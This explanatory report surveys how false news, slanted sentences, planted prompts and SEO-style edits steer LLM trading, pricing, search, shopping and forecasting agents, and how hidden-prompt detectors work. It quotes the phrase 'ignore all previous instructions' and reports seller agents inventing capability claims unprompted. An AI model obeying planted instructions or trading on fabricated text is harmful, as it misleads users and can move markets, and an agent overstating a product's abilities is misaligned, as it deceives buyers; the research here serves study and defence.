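Adding more fake news helped the attacker only modestly. Attacks meant to cause a purchase succeeded 19 percent of the time when 10 percent of articles were fake, and 31 percent of the time when 80 percent were. Most of that increase occurred by the time the share of fake articles reached 40 percent. The insider did far better by changing the information given to the risk manager, succeeding on 96 to 99 percent of days. The risk manager makes the team's final decision, so no later agent could correct the error. This attack requires access to the system, so its success rate doesn't measure the risk from false news.

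In another version of the test, three analysts voted on each trade. False news meant to cause a sale succeeded on only 0.7 percent of days, because the other two analysts usually outvoted the one that had read it. False news meant to cause a purchase succeeded on 44 percent of days, because at least one of the other analysts already favoured buying on 45 percent of days, and the misled analyst's vote then created a majority.

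Sua and colleagues traced how a false impression weakens as it passes through a team. They measured the belief shift

B = average of (f_attack − f_clean)

over the days of the test, where f_attack is an agent's forecast with the fake posts and f_clean is its forecast without them. When 15 percent of the posts were fake, B was −0.78 for the social media analyst and −0.41 for the agent that combined all the analysts' views. At 75 percent, the figures were −1.41 and −0.59. The combining agent also heard from a news analyst and an analyst of the company's finances, and only about half of the pessimism reached its forecast.

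A single agent that read the same material lost much more than the team. With 15 percent fake posts, its return for the month fell by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the team. When the posts were randomly positive or negative, returns rose slightly. A smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same overall pattern. But all these tests cover Apple in November 2021, when its shares rose, so false pessimism was bound to lose money. In a falling market, the same posts might have saved the agent money.

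### When the victim makes money

Wang and Saxena used a backtest, which replays a strategy on historical prices, to measure how false news would affect an investor's account. The agent started with $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. Over two months, they repeatedly fed it either false good news, which made it buy, or a false arrest report, which made it sell or stay out of the market. The table shows how the final balance differed from that of an agent that read only ordinary news.

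| Company | False good news | False bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| Average | +$1,309 | −$309 |

False good news left the victim richer on five of the six stocks, because it led the agent to buy shares that happened to rise. Micron accounts for much of the average gain, but the other five stocks still average +$590. The victims also took more risk than they had chosen. The account's largest fall from its peak grew by 7.9 percentage points on average, and by 16.7 points for Microsoft.

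A single false item raised the victim's final balance slightly, on average by $30 if it was good news and $125 if it was bad. The more reliable result is that each item made the agent trade about $16,000 of shares in the direction the attacker chose. An attacker with only a social media account can't collect any of that money. Someone with capital might profit by trading first, but the simulation doesn't test this, and it assumes that the agent's orders don't move the price.

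The other studies also show that the number of changed decisions is a poor measure of harm. Liu and colleagues' program changed 16 of an agent's 60 decisions (26.7 percent) over 60 days of Bitcoin trading in 2023, but the agent's return barely fell, from 23.5 to 22.3 percent. Three rival methods of writing misinformation each changed between 9 and 13 decisions, and the agent's return rose to between 40 and 53 percent. With so few decisions, a few lucky trades can outweigh all the others, and the program changed only three more decisions than its best rival.

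Na and colleagues measured how changing one day's trading decision affected a $100,000 account. Attempts using false news raised the account's value by $4 on average, while attempts using inserted instructions lowered it by $30. Even the insider who controlled the risk manager cost the victim only $43 per attempt. That insider's typical successful attack did not change the account's value, since an order to sell, for example, has no effect on an account that holds no shares.

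Repeated attacks did more financial damage. The team of three voting analysts beat a buy-and-hold strategy by 12.3 percentage points over three months, but by only 0.3 points when it was fed false news that encouraged it to buy. The backtest left out trading costs, so the real damage from extra trades could be larger.

Yan and colleagues' agent traded about 100 large US stocks for a month. It earned 11.6 percent when it read genuine news, 7.8 percent when it read no news, and 5.3 percent when false stories replaced some of the genuine ones. The benefit of reading genuine news rather than none therefore equals more than half of the drop from 11.6 to 5.3 percent. Compared with reading no news, the false stories reduced the agent's return by 2.6 points.

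A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.8 percent with the false news. Yan and colleagues describe it as more stable, and it did spread its money over more stocks. Their results table has no run of that agent with genuine news, so readers can't tell how much the false stories reduced its return.

### Slanted information for pricing agents

Companies can also use LLM agents to set prices, and a slanted sentence can mislead those agents too. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, simulated markets in which each company's agent set a price in each of 300 rounds. In the two-company version, one company could change how market information appeared to its rival's agent. It could reformat the prices, list the companies in a different order or add a sentence of commentary, but it couldn't alter the prices or give the agent an instruction.

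They measured the effect with the index

Δ = (P − C) / (M − C)

where P is the companies' average profit, C is their profit under ordinary competition and M is their profit if they set prices together like a monopolist. An index of 0 means ordinary competition, and an index below 0 means that the companies earn less than competition would allow. Lee and Park count an attack as successful if it moves the index by more than 0.5.

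A single sentence about a stagnating market and weakening demand started a price war. The index fell from 0.61 to −1.88 with GPT-4o agents, from 0.59 to −1.95 with GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.72 to −0.41 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Reformatting and reordering usually had smaller effects on these three models. Among nine open models, larger ones were not consistently harder to mislead. The sentence moved the index by 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, 1.39 for the 14-billion and 0.35 for the 72-billion.

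Unlike Wang and Saxena, Lee and Park also tested adding neutral sentences. On three small models, the neutral sentences produced no statistically significant change in any of the nine combinations of model and sentence, while the gloomy sentence produced one on all three models. So the agents were reacting mostly to the gloomy sentence's content, not to the presence of an extra sentence.

The sentence was misleading only because demand in the simulation never changed. In a real market, a comment about weakening demand might be useful news, and an agent that ignored all such comments would miss it. A company may also have little reason to try this attack. When the misled agent cut its price, its rival cut its own by 83 to 99 percent as much, so the attacker would probably lose profit too.

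## When false text moves a market

A single trading agent that acts on a false story places one small order, which hardly changes the share price. The price moves only if many traders act on the story before someone corrects it. This happened several times before LLMs could trade.

### From a press release to a tariff rumour

In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, was betting that shares in Emulex, a Californian maker of computer components, would fall. According to the SEC (2000), he had sold short 3,000 shares at about $80 each, which means he had borrowed and sold them and would profit if he could buy them back for less. He then emailed Internet Wire, a press release distributor where he had recently worked, posing as a representative of Emulex. He attached a release falsely stating that the chief executive had resigned, the company was lowering its past earnings and the SEC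 was investigating.

Several news organisations republished the fake Emulex press release the next day. In the following 16 minutes, traders exchanged 2.3 million shares and the price fell by almost $61, according to the SEC's *Mark S. Jakob*. That was more than half the share price, CNNfn's *Emulex hoax investigated* (2000) reported that evening. Emulex temporarily lost $2.2 billion in market value, but the SEC's *Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million. The first figure is larger because market value counts every share at the latest price, including shares whose owners did not trade that morning. The SEC's account does not mention software playing any role in spreading the release.

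In September 2008 a false story about a United Airlines bankruptcy spread by mistake. An employee of Income Securities Advisors searched Google for news of a United bankruptcy and found an undated newspaper article from 2002. The firm put it on its Bloomberg page, according to Techdirt's *United Airlines Shares Plummet 75% On Misinformation; Blame Game Begins* (2008). United's shares fell by as much as 76 percent in a few minutes before Nasdaq halted trading.

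Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, found that the shares closed down 11.2 percent, even though the market knew by then that the story was false. They also found that the effect lasted for days. Four other airlines' shares fell by 26 to 32 percent at their worst that day, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

Software probably had a larger role on 23 April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) account on Twitter and reported two explosions at the White House. KQED (2013) reported that the main US share indexes lost about 1 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The often-quoted loss of $136.5 billion is a Reuters calculation, which International Business Times explains as a 0.93 percent fall applied to the S&P 500's total value of about $14.6 trillion.

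Media companies had been selling machine-readable news since 2006, and some programs also scanned Twitter, according to The Week's *The AP Twitter hack*. Some traders blamed automatic trading for the fall, but Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers were involved. Software also helped to correct the error. Dataminr, which scans tweets for its clients, warned them that the report might be wrong before AP announced the hack.

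In 2023, impostor accounts that Twitter had marked as verified posted a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, along with a fake image. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, count the report among the hoaxes that moved real markets.

The false report of 7 April 2025 seems to have begun as a misunderstanding. Share prices were falling because of President Trump's tariffs, and a Fox News interviewer asked his economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, about a 90-day pause. About two hours later, an X account with 800 followers posted that Trump was considering the pause, according to Euronews (2025). Accounts with far more followers repeated the claim within minutes.

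The S&P 500 rose more than 7 percent, then lost nearly all of the gain when the White House denied the report (Fortune, 2025). Michigan Public (2025) reports that the value of US shares swung by $2.4 trillion in ten minutes. Trading software probably picked up the claim, according to *How an Errant Headline Caused Markets to Surge*, Newser's summary of NBC's reporting. CNBC's presenters read the claim on air at 10:15 while trying to explain the surge, and Reuters published it at 10:19, citing CNBC.

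A cautious reader looking for a second source would therefore have found two major news organisations reporting the story, neither with independent evidence. The price rise that the story caused had also helped to spread it.

No documented case yet shows LLM agents moving a market after reading a false story. Estimates of what they could do come from arithmetic and simulations.

### Price impact

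The simplest model of how orders change a price is

ΔP = λQ

where ΔP is the change in price and Q is net orders, the number of shares in buy orders minus the number in sell orders. Price impact, λ, is the price change per share of net orders. It is small for a heavily traded stock and large for one with few buyers and sellers.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena simulate a market for a share worth $100. The fall in price per share sold, λ, starts at $0.0004, so one agent that sells 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. By the same formula, 200 agents doing so at the same instant would lower it by $24.

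Other traders normally step in before that happens. The simulation includes investors who know what the share is worth and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. If others sell steadily at r shares a second, the price stops falling when these investors are buying just as fast, which happens at

fall in dollars = r / 80

Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second, so the price should fall by $2.50. In the simulation, it fell by 2.6 percent.

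Wang and Saxena then gave 400 agents a fake headline about an SEC investigation. The agents owned 120,000 shares in total and sold most or all of them within about four minutes, and the price fell by about 9.6 percent. Steady selling at that rate would account for just under $6 of the fall. The rest probably happened because each agent sold its whole holding in one order and some orders arrived almost together. The market never crashed when each of 200 agents split its sale into four orders, but it crashed in about nine runs out of ten when each agent used a single order.

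When agents traded as DeepSeek's V4 Flash model did in tests, the headline caused a crash (a fall of at least 5 percent) in 2 percent of runs with 100 agents, 92 percent with 200 and 100 percent with 300. Doubling the number of agents can therefore turn a headline that rarely causes a crash into one that usually does, because the other investors can absorb only a limited number of shares per second.

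### What $16,000 per agent adds up to

In their backtest of false news, Wang and Saxena found that each item of good news made an agent place about $16,000 in orders, or 80 percent of what it could spend. They then multiplied the dollar amount by the number of agents reading the same feed.

The table compares the result with a day's trading in two imaginary stocks, a very large one that trades $10 billion a day and a thin one that trades $5 million.

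| Agents that act | Total orders | Share of the large stock's daily trading | Share of the thin stock's daily trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,000 | 0.0002% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | $16 million | 0.16% | 320% |
| 10,000 | $160 million | 1.6% | 3,200% |

These totals are extrapolated from experiments on one agent at a time, whose orders had no effect on the price. The orders of 1,000 agents equal less than a minute of ordinary trading in the large stock but more than three days' worth in the thinly traded one, where the agents could not fill them at anything close to the current price. The estimate also fits good news better than bad, because an agent can usually sell only the shares it owns.

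The figure of $16,000 is probably much too high for today's retail accounts. Robinhood's agent accounts hold a little over $250 million in total, or roughly $1,700 each. An agent that spent 80 percent of $1,700 would order about $1,300 of shares. A thousand such agents would order $1.3 million, which is a negligible share of a day's trading in the large stock but a quarter of a day's trading in the thin one. Even if every Robinhood agent account put all its money into the large stock, the orders would equal only 2.5 percent of a day's trading.

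The same check applies to the simulated crashes. Wang and Saxena find that 1,500 agents can crash a market five times as deep as their original one, and they note that 1,500 is about 1 percent of Robinhood's agent accounts. But each simulated agent owns $30,000 of a single stock, so together they own $45 million of it, which is nearly a fifth of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts.

For now, retail agents are a danger mainly to thinly traded shares, but that could change quickly. Robinhood had only about 70,000 agent accounts in early July, according to The Information, and other brokers and professional investors also use agents.

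### Do LLM agents trade alike?

Multiplying by the number of agents assumes that they all react in the same way. If their mistakes were independent, some would buy while others sold, and the errors would mostly cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this as

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

where N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's error and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged.

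Researchers tested seven models in 64 invented trading situations. For each model, they removed the part of its response explained by the gap between the share's price and its value, and treated the rest as error. The variance of a single model's error was 0.021, and the average covariance between two models' errors was 0.010. Averaging the responses of even an unlimited number of such models would therefore remove only about half of the variance. Errors were more similar between more capable models, but not significantly more similar between models from the same developer than between models from different developers.

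This evidence is weaker than it looks. The seven models form 21 pairs, but many of these pairs share a model, so they are not independent observations. The situations also differed in recent price trends and analysts' views, so two models that reacted sensibly to an analyst's view would appear to share an error.

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market. When the agents had accurate information, adding more of them brought the price closer to the share's true value. When every agent read eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high, adding more agents moved the price further from the true value. Pricing errors in a market of only LLM agents were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. However, each run used copies of one model, so it could not show whether different models would make the same mistake. The comments were also partly instructions,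 because they told the agents to trade on the lower value.

Ren and colleagues, however, describe Federal Reserve experiments in which LLM agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. But even agents that ignore every other trader will sell together if they read the same headline and treat it as true.

Models sometimes react differently to the same headline. Wang and Saxena showed old hoaxes to three 2026 models. All three sold in every trial after reading a version of the Emulex press release. After the AP tweet, DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 99 percent of trials and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 96 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always held its shares and usually answered that the report needed confirmation.

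For this test the researchers had changed "Barack Obama" to "the President." With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28 percent of trials. Most of its other answers identified the tweet as the 2013 hack or a hoax, but remembering that incident won't protect a model from a hoax it hasn't seen before.

A crash takes more agents when they differ from one another, but it can still happen. When the simulated agents made decisions at different intervals, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13 percent of runs rather than in every run, and 600 crashed it in 97 percent. Real agents also decide at different intervals, particularly if some wait for their owners to approve each trade. Ren and colleagues found no measurement of how alike agents are in live markets.

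### What limits a manipulator

To profit from moving a share price, a manipulator has to take a position in the share before posting and close it before the correction. Wang and Saxena roughly estimate that trading ahead of the misled agents might earn $10 per agent, or $10,000 from a thousand of them. That requires capital, a brokerage account and fast trading. Ren and colleagues cite a simulation in which a trading program that could also post on a social feed learned to mislead a trader that followed sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50 percent.

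Thin trading makes a price easier to move but the profit harder to collect, because the manipulator's own orders move the price as much as anyone else's. In the simulated market, buying 3,000 shares at once before the false post appeared would raise the price by $1.20, and selling them later would push it back down.

A manipulator has more time when the false claim is harder to disprove. The White House could disprove the AP tweet by confirming that the president was fine, and prices fell for only two minutes. An accusation of false accounting takes much longer to disprove. In 2018 a false report that Farmland Partners, a property company, had invented much of its earnings lowered its share price by over 40 percent in a day. The people behind the report had already bet on a fall, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets*. The article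 also describes research by Austin Moss and Betty Liu, who found that writers of fake articles favour companies with complex accounts and publish more just before earnings announcements. Fake articles lose their effect once the company publishes its real results.

Trading halts give people time to check a story, but they work best against sudden falls. US exchanges keep the price of a large stock within 5 percent of its average over the previous five minutes, and pause trading if it stays at that limit for 15 seconds. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the fake headline never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

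Licensed news feeds exclude many false posts. In 2013, according to the Press Herald, one supplier of feeds for trading software left out Twitter because it contained too much noise. But the Emulex release came from a press release service and the United story appeared on Bloomberg, so paying for news would not have kept out either.

Trading surveillance may be the strongest deterrent for people who want to keep their profits. Jakob's trades left records, and six days after his hoax the SEC filed its complaint and a judge froze all his assets (SEC, 2000). Someone who only wants to cause disruption doesn't have to trade, so they don't have to leave such records.

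## Steering AI search, shopping agents and chatbots

People also write for software when share prices aren't at stake. Chatbots now answer many of the questions people used to type into a search engine, and some personal agents compare products and buy them. Shops, publishers and governments therefore have reasons to influence what these systems read.

### How an answer engine chooses its sources

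An AI answer engine, such as ChatGPT with web search or Google's AI Overviews, answers questions in its own words and cites web pages. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, divides the process into steps. The engine first determines whether to search the web. If it searches, it retrieves pages, ranks them and passes the top few to a language model, which writes the answer and attaches the citations.

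A publisher has little influence over whether the engine searches, but some over everything after that. A page has to be open to the engine's crawler and match the question to be retrieved, and its relevance affects its rank. Once the page reaches the model, its wording and evidence affect how much of it ends up in the answer. The chance of a citation is therefore a product:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

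Schulte and colleagues, whom Martinez cites, found that ChatGPT searched the web in only 42 percent of runs. Suppose it retrieves a page in 20 percent of those searches and cites the page 30 percent of the times it retrieves it. The page is then cited in 0.42 × 0.20 × 0.30, or about 2.5 percent, of answers. A rewrite that makes ChatGPT 40 percent more likely to cite the page after retrieving it raises this to about 3.5 percent, as long as the rewrite doesn't make the page harder to retrieve.

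### Which edits raise a page's visibility

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means editing a page so that AI-written answers cite it more often or use more of it. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in November 2023. In their experiment, as Martinez describes it, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries and rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways. They measured the share of words in GPT-3.5's answer that came from that page, giving earlier words more weight.

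An unedited page averaged a 19.3 percent share of the model's answer. Adding quotations raised that share to 27.2 percent and adding statistics raised it to 25.2 percent, while repeating keywords, an old search trick, lowered it to 17.7 percent. Marketers often cite the relative gain from quotations as a promise that generative engine optimization (GEO) increases visibility by up to 40 percent. But the experiment gave the model the page, so it didn't test whether a search would find it.

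Later tests found smaller benefits. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how early an answer cited a page rather than how many of the page's words it used. The paper tested a range of edits on six kinds of content, including news, books and retail products. Only 3 of 54 combinations of edit and content produced a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best edit for retail pages, a summary written for LLMs, moved a page up by 0.36 places on average. Placing the page first in the model's input moved it up by 2.77 places, so ordinary search ranking still matters more than the wording.

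A page's content also matters more than its formatting. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) ran 252,000 trials in which they showed six models pairs of product reviews that differed in one respect. All six models were much more likely to cite a review if it was relevant to the question, came first in the list, stated a price or had a recent date. Formatting had little effect. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), an observational study of two million real citations, also found that pricing pages did better than other kinds of page.

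The result for dates is easy to abuse. The two reviews contained the same facts, so a publisher could benefit from changing 2019 to 2026 without updating anything else.

Some edits backfire because they help a page at one step but hurt it at another. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a benchmark with 171,003 documents that includes the search and ranking steps. Rewriting the main text made pages about 9 percent less likely to reach the top 20 search results, and final citations fell by 6 percent.

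Competitors can make the same edits. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the five-page experiment with software also rewriting zero to four of the rival pages. The table gives a page's average share of the answer, in percent, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

| Edit to the page | No rivals rewritten | Average over zero to four rewritten rivals |
|---|---|---|
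| None | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Added quotations | 22.0 | 19.6 |
| Added statistics | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| Combination chosen by a trained model | 32.6 | 29.9 |

When all four rivals were rewritten, pages with a single edit fell below the 20.0 percent an unedited page started with. The combination chosen by the trained model held up much better, but no rival used that method. The method can't give every publisher 30 percent, because five shares that add up to 100 must average 20. A publisher that does nothing still loses share, so everyone has a reason to keep editing even when nobody gains overall.

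### Clearer writing, invented claims and planted instructions

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Last Choice*, classify GEO edits partly by what they change, such as a page's wording, its claims or its instructions to the model. Martinez proposes four tests for whether an edit is legitimate. The facts and caveats must stay true, the evidence must be checkable, the page must contain no hidden commands, and the publisher must disclose its commercial interest and treat competitors fairly. Stating a real price passes these tests, but inventing a testimonial or telling the model to favour a brand does not.

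Automated rewriting can make a page misleading without anyone intending it. In the experiment by Sourirajan and colleagues, the combination that gained the most visibility also lowered an AI judge's score for faithfulness to the original page from 8.3 to 4.9. The rewriting instructions forbade invented quotations and numbers, and the score doesn't distinguish fabrications from true additions. Still, a publisher who used this method would have to check every sentence the software added.

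Planted instructions have worked on commercial products. Martinez reports that Nestaas and colleagues raised the rate at which a search assistant recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0 to 59.4 percent by adding text meant to manipulate the model. The companies have since changed their products. The researchers attacked their own test pages, so the evidence shows that sellers could do this but not how many do.

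### Product descriptions written for shopping agents

A seller can influence a shopping agent by rewriting a product description, without hidden commands. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), agents chose among eight products in a mock shop. A second AI system rewrote one product's description after seeing competitors' sales data. This raised the product's market share by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the shopping model, but the gain was statistically significant in only a quarter of the experiments.

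Market share can hide how strong an influence is, because a sentence that wins nearly every sale can't win many more. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, solved this by measuring influence in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a sales phrase to one of them and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. The phrase's price-equivalent is

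PE = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ 1/2

where S(g) is how often the model chooses the product with the phrase when it costs a fraction g more than the other one.

Six of the phrases had price-equivalents ranging from 1.6 to 21.4 percent, even though GPT-4o chose the product in at least 95 percent of trials with each when prices were equal. With the strongest phrase, a seller could charge about $182 for headphones that a rival sells for $150 and still win half the sales.

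Some of this may be reasonable, since a product that 10,000 people have bought may be a safer choice if the claim is true. But the model also paid one of the largest premiums for the wording "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it," though both state the same fact. GPT-4o is an old model, and the other models in the study responded differently, so we can infer little about today's agents from the exact premiums.

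AI systems also write product listings, and they can exaggerate without being told to. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up two markets of real software tools, one with ten tools for collecting data from Amazon and the other with ten for Instagram. Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite its description every round. The researchers told the sellers only that their objective was to be selected more often. Buyer agents read the descriptions and chose a tool for each of 360 questions. The researchers had already run every tool, so they knew which ones could answer.

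With all five seller models, the descriptions came to claim more than the tools could do. Four of the models exaggerated mildly, making at most 0.8 claims per description that contradicted the seller's own evidence, and buyers still got their answers. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, made 4.7 such claims per description on Amazon. Sellers copied one another until their descriptions were nearly interchangeable, and buyers started choosing by position in the list. The buyers' success rate fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent, close to the 28 percent expected from random choice.

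The buyers in this market had only the descriptions to guide them, while real shops also show ratings, which help. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a simulated used-car market with visible seller ratings, deceptive sellers took less than 5 percent of revenue when they were 3 of the 12 sellers, and 10 to 17 percent when they were 9 of the 12. Buyers made about 40 percent fewer bids when most sellers were deceptive, which hurt honest sellers too.

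### When the agent pays

Someone who reads a chatbot's recommendation can look at the product before paying for it, but an agent that buys by itself removes that check. Wen and colleagues suggest that as personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark improve, the last choice people need to make may be which AI system to trust with their other choices. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Dots can already make purchases through accounts the user connects.

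The buyer may then pay more because of a well-placed phrase and never know it. Buyers can't easily prevent this with an instruction. Allouah and colleagues told their agents to ignore a product's position on the page, but position still affected their choices. But agents aren't easier to influence than people in every way. Those in the mock shop were less likely to buy products marked as sponsored.

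Sellers face a different risk, because many customers may use the same model and its quirks can then affect a whole market at once. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row of the mock shop to favouring the top row, and products' market shares changed substantially.

### Propaganda for chatbots

Political writers want chatbots to repeat their claims. In February 2024 the French government agency Viginum exposed Pravda, a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers filter out such material, the sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Their main aim appears to have been to get into language models' training data rather than to reach human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

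A 2025 audit by Sadeghi and Blachez, which the same paper cites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses. The figure covers only answers to the auditors' questions, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users see the claims. It also doesn't show that the chatbots learned the claims in training, since a chatbot with web search can find the articles when someone asks.

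*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alyukov and colleagues attributed chatbots' citations of Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, topics on which few reliable pages exist, rather than to the volume of propaganda. If they are right, the millions of propaganda articles matter less than the few that answer a question nobody else has covered.

Guerra and colleagues found or created 56 such voids, published a single page on each and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. The planted page appeared in 31 percent of answers, and in 42 percent when it was on a website that search engines had already indexed or that the researchers had submitted for indexing. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly.

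A chatbot may cite a propagandist's page to warn against it, but only 27 percent of the answers that cited or used the planted page included a warning. About 22 percent of all answers therefore passed on its content without one. The questions were deliberately obscure, and the rate would probably be much lower for a subject that major newspapers cover every day.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Filtering training data, as the TildeOpen developers do, addresses grooming but doesn't stop a chatbot from finding propaganda through search. Publishing accurate answers to obscure questions addresses the data void, but someone has to identify those questions before propagandists do.

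### Fake news for AI forecasters

AI forecasters search the news and estimate the probability of future events, such as an election result or a company's insolvency. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) added LLM-written articles to a collection of 17.4 million real ones and asked small open models 500 questions whose outcomes were already known. They modeled an attacker who could publish articles but had no access to the forecaster.

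A single fake article flipped 56 percent of the forecasts it contradicted, moving them across the 50 percent mark, and five fake articles flipped 69 to 73 percent. Some of these flips were noise, since rerunning the main model without fakes flipped 12 percent of its forecasts and adding five neutral articles flipped up to 30 percent. In one case, five fake articles about missing reserves raised the estimated probability that Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent in 2025 from 15 to 95 percent.

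Stricter selection of sources made the problem worse, because the fake articles addressed the question so directly that they scored higher for relevance than real news. Fakes made up 4.1 of the ten articles in a forecaster that kept up to ten per question, and 3.7 of the five in another that kept only the five most relevant.

Stronger models are not much safer once they have read a fake article. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Placing one fake article among four real ones reversed 82 percent of the stock forecasts that opposed it and 74 percent of forecasts on prediction-market questions. On stocks, the fake changed the model's decision in 64 percent of trials, compared with 22 percent for a genuine article in the same position. Doubt about whether the event had happened appeared in the model's written reasoning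 in only about 6 percent of cases.

A real forecaster has to find the article first. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from their published descriptions and compared them with a simple forecaster that searches once.

| System | Found the fake (stocks) | Forecasts reversed (stocks) | Found the fake (politics) | Forecasts reversed (politics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
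| Single search | 17% | 33% | 33% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster | 88% | 33% | 98% | 63% |
| Grok system | 90% | 41% | 97% | 74% |

The advanced systems run many searches with different wording, which makes them better at finding both real and fake news. Their share of reversed stock forecasts was still similar to the single-search forecaster's, partly because many of that forecaster's reversals happened by chance. It often predicts tiny price moves, and about 20 percent of its stock forecasts changed direction even when it hadn't read the fake news. On political questions, where chance reversals are rarer, the advanced systems were misled at least twice as often as the single-search forecaster.

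These systems searched a fixed archive of a few thousand passages. A fake would have far more competition on the open web. The forecaster's owner might not notice a fake that did get through, because average accuracy barely changed in the stock tests. The fakes pushed forecasts towards the right answer about as often as towards the wrong one.

### The comparison with search spam

Website owners have tried to fool search engines for decades. Walsh (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that white text on a white background was a ranking trick 25 years ago. Early search engines relied heavily on the words in a page, so spammers repeated popular ones. When Google began to count links between pages, spammers built networks of sites that linked to one another. Search engines kept changing their rules and stayed useful, which is a reason to expect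 that answer engines can survive manipulation too.

Much of the competition over search rankings carries over to AI search. A trick still loses value as competitors adopt it, because visibility is relative, and a page still has to rank well in a search before a model will read it. An answer engine built on an established search index also benefits from that index's spam filters.

But a search engine never followed instructions in the pages it ranked, and it left the final choice to a person. Someone who searched for an obscure supplement and found only odd blogs and forums could see that something was wrong. Guerra and colleagues note that a chatbot's fluent answer hides this warning sign. A spammer also had to persuade whoever clicked on the page, while a seller who writes a listing for a shopping agent may only have to persuade the agent.

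False claims are also harder to remove from a model than from a search index. A search engine can drop a spam page as soon as it finds it, but a claim that a model learned in training can remain in the model after the page is gone.

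## Detecting text written to mislead machines

A detector needs something to compare a suspicious text with. Hidden text doesn't match the page that people see, and the tone a company chooses to mislead machines may not match its results. A well-written false report conflicts only with actual events, so it is much harder to detect.

### Comparing the file with the page

Software can expose hidden text by reading a page twice, once from the file and once from a picture of it. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that works in four steps:

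1. It extracts each block of text from the file and looks for phrases similar to known hidden prompts, such as "give a positive review."
2. It finds the smallest area of the page that contains a suspicious block and draws that area as an image.
3. It runs optical character recognition (OCR) on the image to recover the words a person could see.
4. It reports any suspicious words that are in the file but missing from the image.

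This works however the writer hid the text. The tool found the prompt in all 26 of Murray's test files, which used white letters, tiny type, text off the page or under an image, and fonts that display every letter as a blank. It also found the prompts in 113 real CVs, papers and web pages. On 3,257 papers accepted by the ICML conference in 2025, it raised three false alarms (0.09 percent) and took about 68 seconds per paper on a laptop.

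The perfect score on real documents overstates how well the tool works, because Murray found most of those documents by searching Google for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions," which is also on the tool's list of ten phrases. The hidden words about losses and job cuts that Rizvani and colleagues put in headlines contain no instruction, so the tool would probably miss them.

A version for finance would have to compare all the text, which would take longer and produce more OCR errors. It would also have to ignore the ordinary hidden data tags in SEC filings. But it couldn't skip all the parts that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, report that about 70 percent of the instructions they found on web pages were in such parts.

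A detector can also inspect the commands that draw the page. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, trained one on artificial PDFs to use both the words and visual clues, such as white letters or text placed off the page. It caught 971 of 973 files with hidden prompts and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 others (4 percent). PromptGuard, a Meta classifier that received only the extracted text, caught 25 percent.

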